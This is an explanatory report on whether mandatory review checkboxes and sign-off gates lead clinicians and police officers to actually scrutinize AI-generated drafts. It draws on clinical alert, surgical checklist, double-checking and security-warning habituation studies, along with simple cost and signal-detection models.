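# Do mandatory review checkboxes make people scrutinize AI drafts?

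## What is a mandatory review gate, and what is it meant to achieve?

A mandatory review gate is a step in software that a person must complete before an AI system's output can take effect. The output may be text, such as a letter or a police report, or an action, such as a command that an AI agent has proposed to run. For example, a patient might message his physician to ask whether he should keep taking a tablet that upsets his stomach, and a language model might draft the reply. The physician can't send that reply under her name until she ticks a box labeled "I have reviewed this message."

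The software stores the same tick whether the reviewer checked every line of the draft against the patient's chart or read only the opening sentence.

The box in this scene is a simplification, but the rest is ordinary practice. *When AI Writes Back* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 physicians who were using a drafting tool from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, that runs on an OpenAI model. Drafts appeared after a physician had completed an acknowledgement process, so the gate seems to have applied to the tool as a whole and not to each message. At UC San Diego Health, physicians edit and approve a draft before it goes to the patient, according to UC San Diego Today's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot*. Ochsner Health, another American health system, requires a care team member to review each message first, according to the AMA's *Never terse, always on*. Police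 departments have something similar in Draft One, an Axon product that turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft report that the officer must then sign for.

### What a gate can demand

The least a designer can do is display a notice. Medbridge, whose software lets clinicians message their patients, always shows a disclaimer beside its suggested replies stating that AI content "is not a substitute for clinical judgment." Its help page, *How can I use AI Messaging*, also tells clinicians to always review and edit the suggestions. The disclaimer is not strictly a gate, because nobody has to respond to it, but it provides a baseline for comparing the other designs.

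The weakest real gate is an acknowledgement, in which a person ticks a box or clicks a button to state that she has seen or reviewed the output. If she signs the statement and others can hold her to it, the acknowledgement becomes an attestation. Draft One includes an attestation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes an officer signing that Draft One generated the report, that he has reviewed it, and that he has made the edits needed to match his own recollection. He is declaring much more than that he has seen the report, though the physical action is much the same.

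Other gates require a reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. A clinician who overrode it had to give what the study calls an accountable justification, but could do so by picking "will discuss with patient" or a similar line from a list. Adding a comment was optional, so giving a reason could take only one more click. In the rest of this report, "accountable justification" means only a written reason that colleagues can later see.

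A gate can also require the user to work on the draft's content. Draft One inserts bracketed placeholders that the officer has to fill in. In *Reporting Live*, the maker says police agencies can also choose to have obvious errors planted in the draft, which the officer must remove before submitting. Psychologists and designers call this kind of step a cognitive forcing function, because the user has to think about the content before going on. But these tasks may require little thought. An officer can delete a placeholder quickly, as EFF points out, and the planted errors are meant to be easy to find. Removing one shows that the officer saw that sentence, which is some evidence of reading but not much evidence that he would notice a subtle mistake elsewhere in the report.

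The most demanding gate gives the decision to a third party instead of the user. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, give the example of an order that can go ahead only after a call to a pharmacist or a medical specialist. The equivalent for the drafted reply would be requiring a colleague to release it.

Products combine different kinds of review gates. A police officer using Draft One may encounter placeholders, planted errors and a signature requirement in a single report. If the officer's reports were accurate, that alone would not show which of these gates was responsible.

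### What the tick is for

A hospital may want the checkbox to get physicians to read drafts carefully, to record who is responsible for each message, or to keep bad messages from going out. People who defend review gates often switch between these purposes, but a gate can serve one well and another hardly at all.

Scrutiny means reading the output closely enough to have a real chance of noticing an important error. Axon clearly wants this from officers. Noah Spitzer-Williams, who manages its AI products, told Police Magazine that "it shouldn't be too easy to breeze through the experience," and that the company wants enough friction for officers to take every step seriously.

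A review gate can also be meant to assign responsibility. UC San Diego Health adds a line to AI-assisted replies naming the physician who reviewed and edited them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*. A technical standard for health records, HL7's *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1*, likewise includes a function for recording which medication alerts clinicians override and why. The physicians whom Hu and colleagues interviewed mostly accepted this responsibility. One compared signing off on an AI draft to signing off on a reply by a nurse or a resident, and said that if a doctor fails to vet a message thoroughly, "the ethics is on the part of the physician, not the AI."

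The model for blocking bad output is the hard stop on medication orders. AHRQ PSNet's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) describes stops in the electronic record that prevent a clinician from continuing with an unsafe drug. These stops work because the software contains a rule for recognizing the unsafe order. A review checkbox has no such rule, so it holds back a bad draft only when the physician scrutinizes it closely enough to notice that it is bad.

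The record does not depend on a physician's scrutiny. If every physician in a hospital ticked the box within a second of opening the draft, the log would still have a name and a time for each message, and patients would still read that a doctor had reviewed their replies. The City of Boulder combines the two aims when it writes, in its account of how its police use Draft One, that human review and approval ensure "accuracy and ownership." The signature secures ownership, but accuracy also requires somebody to read the report.

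This report examines whether mandatory review gates make people scrutinize AI drafts. A gate that doesn't may still be worth keeping for the record it creates, but its owners should not count it as a check on errors. One physician in the UC Irvine interviews worried that overworked medical assistants "may just point and click." The researchers did not observe this behavior, so the comment isn't evidence that it happens, but it is the right thing to worry about.

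### When is a stop "hard"?

Much of the evidence on gates comes from clinical software, where researchers sort alerts into passive alerts, soft stops and hard stops. But they disagree about which of these terms covers a step like a mandatory checkbox.

In 2018 Emily Powers and colleagues at Yale published a systematic review of hard stops. According to AMIA's *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020), the review aimed in part to standardize the definitions of hard stops, soft stops and passive alerts. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* quotes these definitions. With a hard stop, the user either cannot take the action at all or is "allowed to proceed only with the external override of a third party." With a soft stop, she can go against the alert after entering "an active acknowledgement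 reason." A passive alert presents information and requires no response.

*Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers about a state law that capped a patient's first opioid prescription at five days' supply for acute pain and seven after surgery. It defines a hard stop as any alert that the prescriber must respond to in order to move forward, and a soft stop as one the prescriber can close without making a decision. One prescriber described a flag in the charting system with a question about whether the order complied with the law: "We have to click yes or no." Another described a system that would not accept an order beyond the legal limit. The study classes both as hard stops, even though anyone can answer the first with one click and the second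 blocks the order outright.

Oddly, Blackburn and colleagues cite the Powers review for their scheme. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, a review of 27 studies, also cites Powers for its scheme, but counts two types of hard stop: an "interruptive alert" that needs only a click, and a "restrictive hard-stop" that may require the physician to telephone the laboratory director. TechTarget's article begins with the loose meaning, then quotes the strict one. Feldman and colleagues stay closer to Powers, saying that a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement, while users can get past a hard stop only by taking significant action.

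The physician's tick box is therefore a soft stop under the Powers and Feldman definitions, but a hard stop under Blackburn's. (On a very strict reading of Powers, it barely qualifies as soft, since the physician gives no reason.) The difference matters because the Powers review reported mostly favorable results for hard stops. Someone defending a mandatory checkbox could combine Blackburn's looser definition with those results and claim support from studies in which the software would not let the order through.

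The strict definition does not fully separate hard stops from review checkboxes. Some of the hard stops in the Powers review, as TechTarget describes them, were required fields that the clinician had to fill in before continuing, which she could do without anyone's permission. A required field is closer to a review checkbox than a call to the pharmacist is, so a reader has to look at what each study built as well as the label.

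Here, a soft stop is an interruption that the user can get past alone, by acknowledging it or giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the action or allows it only with a third party's permission. By these definitions, a mandatory review checkbox is a soft stop.

### Alerts fire on suspicion and checkboxes do not

The way clinical alerts are triggered is a bigger obstacle to borrowing clinical evidence than vocabulary is. An alert in a health record appears because the software has found something. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Best Practice Advisories Policy Term Definition* defines such advisories as alerts "built upon pre-established criteria." Powers and colleagues estimate that alerts appear on 6 to 8 percent of the orders clinicians enter. Each alert identifies a suspected problem, such as an allergy to the drug ordered or a test the patient has already had.

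A review checkbox appears on all hundred drafts, with the same wording whether the reply is correct or doubles the dose. The checkbox doesn't show whether a draft contains an error or where it might be, so the physician has to find any errors herself.

When a clinician dismisses an alert, she goes ahead against a specific piece of advice. Researchers call this an override, and an expert can later review the chart and judge whether she was right. Ticking a review box doesn't go against any advice, and careful and careless readers both do it. Override rates from alert research therefore don't measure the share of AI drafts that nobody checks.

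It is also unclear whether clinical alert studies overstate or understate how often people would ignore a review checkbox. Many alerts are irrelevant, so a clinician who dismisses them may be acting sensibly, whereas an AI draft needs reading every time. A physician also has her own reason to read a message that will carry her name. On the other hand, if people hurry past prompts that name a particular danger, a prompt that names none seems unlikely to slow them down more. The yes-or-no question in North Carolina is probably the closest clinical equivalent of the review checkbox, because the prescriber vouches for her own conduct, but it concerned only one rule about one class of drugs. Clinical alert studies are a fair guide to how people treat recurring prompts, but a much poorer guide to whether people find mistakes in a page of fluent text.

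### Automation bias, habituation and alert fatigue

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, with the clinician as the "final filter." It adds that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Three terms for the ways they fall short recur throughout the research.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. AHRQ associates it especially with time pressure and heavy workloads, the same conditions that lead hospitals to adopt drafting tools. Accepting output that is wrong is called overreliance.

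Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. Here the stimulus is the checkbox, which the physician no longer really notices. This differs from automation bias, which is trusting the draft too much, so she could thoroughly distrust the AI and still tick the box by reflex. One of the North Carolina prescribers described being "so trained to click through things" in the record system.

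Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts because of their number, repetition or irrelevance. It depends on all the prompts a person sees in a working day, so someone who has already seen forty pop-ups may pay less attention to a new checkbox. The term is popular but loosely defined. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of how to measure it.

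## How can anyone tell whether a draft was really reviewed?

Suppose an AI-drafted reply tells a patient to take his tablet twice a day when his chart says once. The physician will correct the mistake only if she reads that sentence, notices that the dose is wrong, and then changes it. Over many drafts, those steps multiply:

share of errors corrected = P(read) × P(noticed if read) × P(fixed if noticed)

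P stands for probability. The second term covers only the errors that physicians read, and the third covers only those they notice. With invented numbers, if physicians read 70 percent of the passages that contain errors, notice half of the errors they read, and fix 90 percent of those they notice, then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.315. They correct a little under a third of the errors, and the rest reach patients.

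A review gate that made everyone read everything would raise the first term to 1 and the result to 0.45, so reviewers would still miss more than half of the errors. The actual result would probably be lower, because someone who reads only because the software requires it may notice less than someone who reads because she is worried about the draft.

A ticked checkbox looks the same whichever step fails, so it measures none of the three terms. The physician could even notice the wrong dose, leave it uncorrected and still tick the box.

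Researchers who model oversight treat correcting an error as a separate step from detecting it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes monitoring, which includes detecting a problem, from intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to act on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviewers working through payment errors that an AI system has flagged in the main US food assistance program. With the AI's detection rate held at 80 percent, 17 jurisdictions reached the target when reviewers corrected 60 percent of the real errors flagged to them, and 21 did when reviewers corrected all of them. The 60 percent figure was assumed rather than measured in real reviewers. But a physician with twelve messages waiting could easily notice an odd sentence and leave it, or replace one wrong dose with another.

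### What the usual numbers record

The completion rate is the easiest number to report, but it doesn't measure scrutiny. If the software won't send a message without a tick, the rate is 100 percent by design and shows only that the software works. If staff can skip the step, the rate shows how often they recorded it as done. CMH's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL) Archives* (2023), one hospital's public record, lists completion rates between 97 and 100 percent for every half-year from 2013 to 2019, so its staff nearly always recorded a checklist as complete.

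An approval rate below 100 percent doesn't show that a reviewer read the drafts, although one who approves everything is presumably not checking much. If 30 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970, or 97 percent. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30 drafts at random also approves 97 percent, but his rejections will include only about one faulty draft on average (30 × 0.03 = 0.9). The table adds a reviewer who approves everything and one who is careful but fallible.

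| Reviewer | Approval rate | Faulty drafts caught, of 30 | Sound drafts rejected, of 970 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 97% | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects 30 at random | 97% | about 1 | about 29 | about 94% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| Careful but fallible | 97.5% | 15 | 10 | 97.5% |

The share of correct decisions barely distinguishes a careful reviewer from one who never looks. The careful reviewer stops half of the faulty drafts but scores only half a percentage point higher. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, face the same problem in designing tests of how well people work with AI. They use "AI floor" for the success rate of the lowest-effort strategy available, such as submitting the AI's answer unchanged. For these 1,000 drafts the floor is 97 percent, and any score has to be compared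 with that figure.

For checking tasks, Peh and colleagues turn to signal detection theory, which keeps two rates apart. The hit rate is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that she flags. The random rejecter scores 3 percent on both, which is what having no ability to tell good drafts from bad looks like. The careful reviewer scores 50 percent and about 1 percent. A standard measure of the difference is

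d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It comes to 0 for the random rejecter and about 2.3 for the careful one. The theory also has a term, the criterion, for how much evidence a reviewer wants before she flags anything. A stern warning on the review screen might lower her criterion, so that she rejects more faulty drafts and more sound ones, without making her any better at telling them apart.

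An approval rate means little unless you know how many items deserved approval. This applies to Anthropic's published figures on approvals of its coding agent's actions, and to override rates in clinical software, where some overrides are justified.

Time on screen can rule out a full reading but can't confirm one. A 300-word reply takes about 75 seconds to read at an ordinary pace of about 240 words a minute, so a physician who approves it after four seconds has not read it all. If she approves it after ninety seconds, she may have read it closely, or she may have been on the phone. Staff who learn that the hospital treats approvals in under thirty seconds as suspicious can also wait that long without reading the draft.

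Edits are better evidence of reading, because a physician can't change a phrase without getting to it. But she may change "Hi" to "Dear Mr. Lopez" and leave a doubled dose two lines below. Also, a draft with nothing wrong in it needs no edits. If the vendor improved the model so that 10 drafts in 1,000 were faulty instead of 30, physicians might edit less while reading just as carefully.

### Errors planted on purpose

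None of these measures gives the detection rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch. A hospital can count the errors its physicians corrected, but it doesn't know how many errors there were. It could pay experts to recheck drafts, but if 3 in 100 drafts are faulty, the experts would have to check nearly 700 to find 20 faulty ones. It is cheaper to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in drafts and count how many the physicians correct. If they correct 10 of 20 planted wrong doses, the hospital can directly estimate the detection rate at 50%.

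The catch rate is a rough estimate. With 10 errors caught out of 20, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 27 to 73 percent, so a test of this size couldn't distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. A missed error also doesn't show which step failed, unless the hospital has some evidence of what the physician read. And someone has to make sure that planted errors the physician misses never reach a patient.

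In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI systems, not human reviewers, by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Because the errors were known, Litvak could compare the systems, and found that the best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A hospital that planted only wrong doses would not learn whether its physicians notice that a reply fails to tell the patient when to seek urgent care.

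Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system that objected to many sound passages could have scored well. Litvak also cautions that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with the errors in real papers. This second problem is probably more serious for AI drafts, because a language model's mistakes tend to fit smoothly into the surrounding text, while a person inventing mistakes for a test may make them too easy to spot, like the deliberately obvious ones in Draft One.

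The other distortion is that reviewers may look harder when they expect to find something. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a version of this on a Claude model that checked drafts against companies' financial statements, looking up one line at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile once more than 4.5 percent of drafts were faulty (27 minutes divided by 600). When the experimenters told the model the true error rate, it checked more as that rate went up. It caught 32 percent of the seeded errors with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine.

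A model following prices in a prompt is weak evidence about tired physicians. Still, searching harder where errors are common is sensible for anyone, and it means that a study in which a fifth of the drafts are faulty, and the participants know it, will probably overstate how well the same people check in a clinic where the figure is 3 percent. The best test would scatter a few realistic errors through ordinary work without telling anyone which day to expect them. (Regular planting may also keep reviewers alert, in which case the hospital is changing the behavior it set out to measure.)

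### What observers saw in operating rooms

Nobody can tell what a physician took in by watching her read silently. But surgical teams work through their safety checklists aloud, so researchers have been able to compare the records with what people did.

Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, studied 142 operations at a children's hospital in Houston. Staff had documented the pre-incision checklist as complete in every operation, but adherence to the individual items was poor. The researchers attributed this to how the hospital had introduced the checklist.

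In a follow-up study at the same hospital, trained observers watched 144 operations in the first year (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014, *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*). The median team completed 4 of 14 checkpoints, and no team completed them all. The hospital then held safety workshops, adapted the checklist to what its staff wanted, and introduced report cards. By the last year, the median was 14, and 61 percent of teams completed every checkpoint. The completion record could not show this improvement because it already stood at 100 percent.

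Even a trained observer can miss whether a team is paying attention to a checklist as they complete it. *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* (Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes compliance (the team did the checklist), adherence (it did every part) and fidelity (it did the checklist "with intent and meaning"). The paper reviews a Houston study of 1,346 checklist performances in which adherence to the pre-incision checklist rose while fidelity fell. In the paper's own survey of 353 pediatric surgeons, 93.6 percent reported using checklists, but only 54.7 percent thought checklists made patients safer. One surgeon wrote that people "go through the motions but don't really pay attention."

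The size of the Houston gap shouldn't be applied to AI drafts, because a team can skip ten items on a list of fourteen, whereas a review checkbox covers one act by one person. But a review record can also be complete when most of the work behind it is missing, and no one finds out until someone checks whether the work was done.

### Mandated checklists in Ontario

The argument for surgical checklists relies heavily on a 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues. After eight hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist, deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. Ontario's health ministry then required its hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist.

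*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. Deaths within 30 days of surgery or in hospital went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving of deaths in the WHO study. Meanwhile, the hospitals' self-reported compliance never fell below 98 percent after June 2010.

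Urbach and colleagues allow that the checklists themselves may have failed, or that the teams may not really have done them. Ontario required no formal team training, and they cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 percent of procedures. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams completed the whole list, but Urbach and colleagues think selection probably explains much of the worse result where teams left it unfinished. A team rushing a dying patient into surgery is more likely to skip items, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

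They also suspect that the earlier results were too good. The WHO study compared hospitals before and after without a control group, and the hospitals knew that researchers were studying them. People often perform better when they know that someone is watching, which is called the Hawthorne effect. (It is the same weakness that an announced test with planted errors has.)

The critics mostly took the other side. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the accompanying editorial, doubted the compliance figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In a reply published by Longwoods, the writers objected to the study's methods and conclusions and worried that it would do patients a disservice. One of them had traveled across Canada helping hospitals introduce the checklist, so he knew the program firsthand but also had a stake in it.

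Poor adherence is a plausible but incomplete explanation for Ontario. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* notes that the hospitals in the WHO study also improved without completing every item, and that people still debate whether the checklist or a change in the culture around it caused the improvement. Urbach's group returned to the subject that December in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada: Overpromised or Underdelivered?* The province's compliance data could not answer that question, because a hospital that did every check and a hospital that merely ticked the form would both have reported about 99 percent. A health system that logs only ticks on AI drafts will have the same problem when it first tries to work out why bad messages are still getting through.

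### Two nurses, one answer

Hospitals commonly require a second nurse to check certain medications before the first nurse gives them. This is closer to reviewing an AI draft, since one person verifies work that someone else has done. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a check documented as complete was not necessarily independent and "cognitively active".

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose later compared the observations with patients' records to identify errors.

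Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses carried one out for 93.5 percent of them. But only 36 doses, or 1 percent, got an independent check. Nearly all the other checks were "primed," meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, as when a nurse asks, "Five milligrams, right?"

These mandatory checks had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. This result applies only to primed checks, because the 36 independent checks were too few to judge. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found insufficient evidence that double-checking is better than single-checking, and noted that most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.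 The intensive care study itself reports a 30 percent lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, so the evidence is mixed.

The checks in the children's hospital also took time, averaging 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Anyone who measured scrutiny by time would have rated them highly.

Reviewing an AI draft is nearly always a primed check because the physician sees the proposed answer before working out her own, and the draft usually sounds certain. The Westbrook study is therefore more relevant to review gates than its setting suggests, although a nurse can question her colleague about a dose, while a physician may have only the draft and the chart.

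Under the policy, nurses could choose whether to double-check another 1,577 doses, and they did so 26 percent of the time. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for the double-checked doses, and the errors that did occur were potentially less serious. Since nobody assigned the checks at random, the nurses who asked for one may have been more careful to begin with, or may have had more time. A nurse who asks for a second look may also have a particular doubt, so her colleague would know what to look for.

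## Why do people click through a gate without reading?

Reading an AI draft takes a physician time whether or not the draft contains a mistake, but it helps only if there is a mistake and she notices it. A simple model of this tradeoff shows when she is better off ticking the box without reading the draft, and why a plain checkbox should make little difference to that choice. People also click through out of habit, and experiments on security warnings and consent screens give some idea of how much habit matters.

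### When does reading pay?

The model has five terms, with all costs measured in minutes of the physician's time:

- e is the chance that a draft contains an error that matters.
- d is the chance that she notices the error if she reads the draft (and, for simplicity, fixes it).
- L is her own loss if the error gets through.
- c is the cost of reading the draft.
- k is the cost of ticking the box.

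If she reads the draft and then ticks, she pays for both, and she still bears the loss from any error she reads past:

c + k + e(1 − d)L

If she ticks without reading, she saves the reading time but bears the loss from every error:

k + eL

Reading is the better choice when it gives the smaller total. Both totals contain k and eL, so these cancel, which leaves

c < e × d × L

In words, reading pays only if it takes less time than it saves on average.

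Suppose that 2 percent of drafts contain an error that matters, that the physician notices 60 percent of the errors she reads, and that each error that gets through takes her an hour of phone calls and corrections. Reading a draft then saves her 0.02 × 0.6 × 60 = 0.72 minutes on average. If the draft takes 1.5 minutes to read, she loses time by reading it. If 10 percent of drafts contained such an error, reading would save 3.6 minutes, more than the 1.5 it takes. She would break even at an error rate of about 4.2 percent.

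Careful and careless physicians both have to tick the box, so the effort of ticking doesn't affect whether they choose to read the draft. If a hospital replaced its one checkbox with three, its physicians would be more annoyed but would have no more reason to read.

In the model, better drafts also weaken the reason to read. Suppose the vendor improves its system so that 4 percent of drafts are faulty instead of 5 percent. At 5 percent, reading saves 1.8 minutes, so the physician reads. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are faulty, and she catches 30 and lets 20 through. At 4 percent, reading saves only 1.44 minutes, so she stops, and all 40 faulty drafts go out, twice as many as before. The error rate would have to fall below 2 percent for patients to be better off than they were with the original system.

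Real people don't abruptly stop checking at a threshold like this, partly because they can skim. If a 20-second (0.33-minute) skim catches 30 percent of errors, it saves 0.36 minutes on average at a 2 percent error rate, so it is just worth doing, while a full reading isn't. A physician who fixes the greeting but misses the doubled dose may therefore be doing roughly what the model predicts.

L is probably the most important term because it covers only the reviewer's own loss. Suppose each error also causes the patient and the hospital a combined loss equivalent to ten hours. Reading a draft is then worth almost 8 minutes to everyone together, but still only 0.72 minutes to the physician. The hospital can therefore reasonably want her to read drafts that she, counting only her own time, would reasonably skip. Most physicians presumably care what happens to their patients, which raises L well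 above the time a few phone calls take. But a physician with 40 drafts a day would need an hour to read them all, which she could otherwise spend on other patients.

### Herley's argument about security advice

This line of reasoning comes from computer security. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are usually behaving rationally. Advice is worth following, on this view, only if

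ΔCost < Δp × H

where ΔCost is the added effort, Δp is the reduction in the chance of harm, and H is the size of the harm. For an AI draft, the added effort is c, the reduction in the chance of harm is e × d, and the harm is L.

Herley's example is phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website to steal passwords. An estimated 0.37 percent of users fell victim each year. If each victim spent ten hours sorting it out, the average user would lose 2.22 minutes a year to phishing. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. Banks also usually refunded stolen money, so users risked little of their own.

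Browser warnings about invalid security certificates were even less worth reading. As far as Herley could determine, practically all of them were false alarms, and he found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. With e that close to zero, no plausible loss would justify reading them.

Herley's argument explains why a physician might skip reading a draft, but it doesn't show that skipping is harmless. Herley added up the time lost across all users and found that security advice wasted more of it than the attacks did, so users as a group were better off when people ignored the advice. But when a physician saves a minute and a half by not reading a draft, the harm from a wrong dose falls on the patient, who had no part in that decision.

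The burden of inspecting web addresses was 164 times the benefit it could bring, whereas the burden of reading the draft in the example is about twice the benefit. A modest change to the gate could therefore make reading worthwhile, but only if it changes the right term in this comparison.

### What a stronger gate would change

The table applies the model to several kinds of gate, using the example with a 2 percent error rate, in which reading takes 1.5 minutes and saves 0.72.

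| Gate | Term it changes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| More checkboxes | k, which cancels | No change |
| A forced wait of one minute | The extra cost of reading, because she can read during the wait | Reading adds only 0.5 minutes, so it pays |
| Links from each claim to the patient's chart | c falls and d may rise | At the same d, reading pays if it takes less than 0.72 minutes |
| A signed attestation, or a written reason that colleagues can see | L rises, if anyone follows up | Reading pays once L exceeds 125 minutes |
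| Seeded errors in a further 5 percent of drafts | e rises to 7 percent | Reading saves 2.5 minutes, if missing a planted error costs her as much as missing a real one |
| A gate only on drafts that another system has flagged | e rises for those drafts | Depends on how good the flags are |
| Release by a colleague | A second reviewer faces the same choice, with a lower e | Reading saves the colleague 0.29 minutes |

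The last row assumes that the physician catches 60 percent of the errors, so only 0.8 percent of the drafts her colleague sees are faulty. He has even less reason to read them than she did. Perhaps neither of them will read the drafts if each assumes that the other is doing so.

These predictions come from a simple model, and some could easily be wrong. A forced wait reduces the time that reading takes away from other work only if the physician can't answer another message while she waits. A signature raises L only if she believes someone might hold her to it.

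A physician can also ignore the draft and write her own reply, an option the model doesn't include. She may then never have to pass the gate, so a very laborious gate can drive people away from the tool without making anyone read more carefully.

### Do higher stakes make people look?

If people weigh effort against risk, they should pay more attention when they have more to lose. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 1,236 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants answered a series of pop-up dialogs, each naming the signer of a message. They were told to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown."

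Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted a message from "Unknown." The share of wrong choices was 12 percentage points lower with the smaller payment, and 14 points lower with the larger one, than among participants who had no bonus to lose. People evidently respond to the potential loss, L, even when it is a few cents.

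The money didn't make them reliably careful, though. Most participants who lost their bonus lost it at the first opportunity, right after the opening run of safe dialogs. Losing more money the first time was only weakly correlated with doing better afterwards (0.13). A physician may get no such feedback, because she often won't find out that an error reached the patient.

People's own accounts of their attention were not much help either. Participants who said the bonus had made them read very carefully finished with an average of 43 cents, versus 39 cents for those who said it had made no difference.

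*Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier banking experiment that supports the same conclusion. Two thirds of the participants who were playing a role ignored every sign of danger. Having something real to lose helped a good deal, but one third of those using their own passwords still ignored every sign.

### Clicking out of habit

The cost model describes a decision about whether to read, but a physician who has ticked the same box five hundred times may be clicking by reflex. Such habituation is hard to demonstrate, because someone who has decided that reading isn't worth the time will click just as quickly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists 11 earlier studies of habituation to security warnings. In seven of them, the researchers inferred habituation from people's behavior without measuring it.

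Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing how a warning looks without changing what it means. The new look may make people look again if they were clicking through out of habit, but it gives them no new reason to read if they were weighing whether the warning is worth the effort of reading.

In 2015, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional MRI to measure people's brain activity as they viewed repeated warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure and kept falling with further exposures. It fell less when the warnings were "polymorphic", meaning that their appearance kept changing.

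Vance and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, then followed 15 people over five days. Each day the participants lay in a scanner and rated the severity of security warnings while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The rest varied between four designs: an added symbol, a red background, a jiggling animation and a zoom.

The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one point. The average fell from 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. Within a day, people made about 0.31 fewer fixations each time an unchanging warning reappeared. Varying the warning's look slowed this habituation by about a third, to about 0.20 fewer fixations each time.

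Fewer fixations don't necessarily mean less understanding, since a person who already knows what a warning says needs fewer looks to recognize it. The participants also had no decision to make and nothing to lose. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw an average of about five privacy warnings a day while installing apps on mobile devices. Adherence fell substantially over the three weeks, but more slowly among people whose warnings kept changing. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a BYU Marriott School of Business news release about the research, gives the benefit of changing the design as "20 percent more of the time."

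*Gradual Interventions* (2026) reports a seven-day field study of 104 people in which a pop-up meant to interrupt endless scrolling on apps like TikTok was "initially effective." The word "initially" suggests the effect may fade, which is a good reason to distrust any one-day test of a gate.

Habit can also carry over from one kind of screen to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. The more a dialog resembled a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording lowered the rate of consent, as did button labels that presented the decision as voluntary, although social psychologists had found that polite requests make people more likely to agree.

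Böhme and Köpsell argue that years of compulsory license agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one. They couldn't observe attention directly, so they used response times and visits to the help pages as signs of whether a user had thought about the question. There was also no right answer, since a person could read every word and still agree. But the design of the dialog changed how often people consented, which is hard to explain if they were only weighing the terms.

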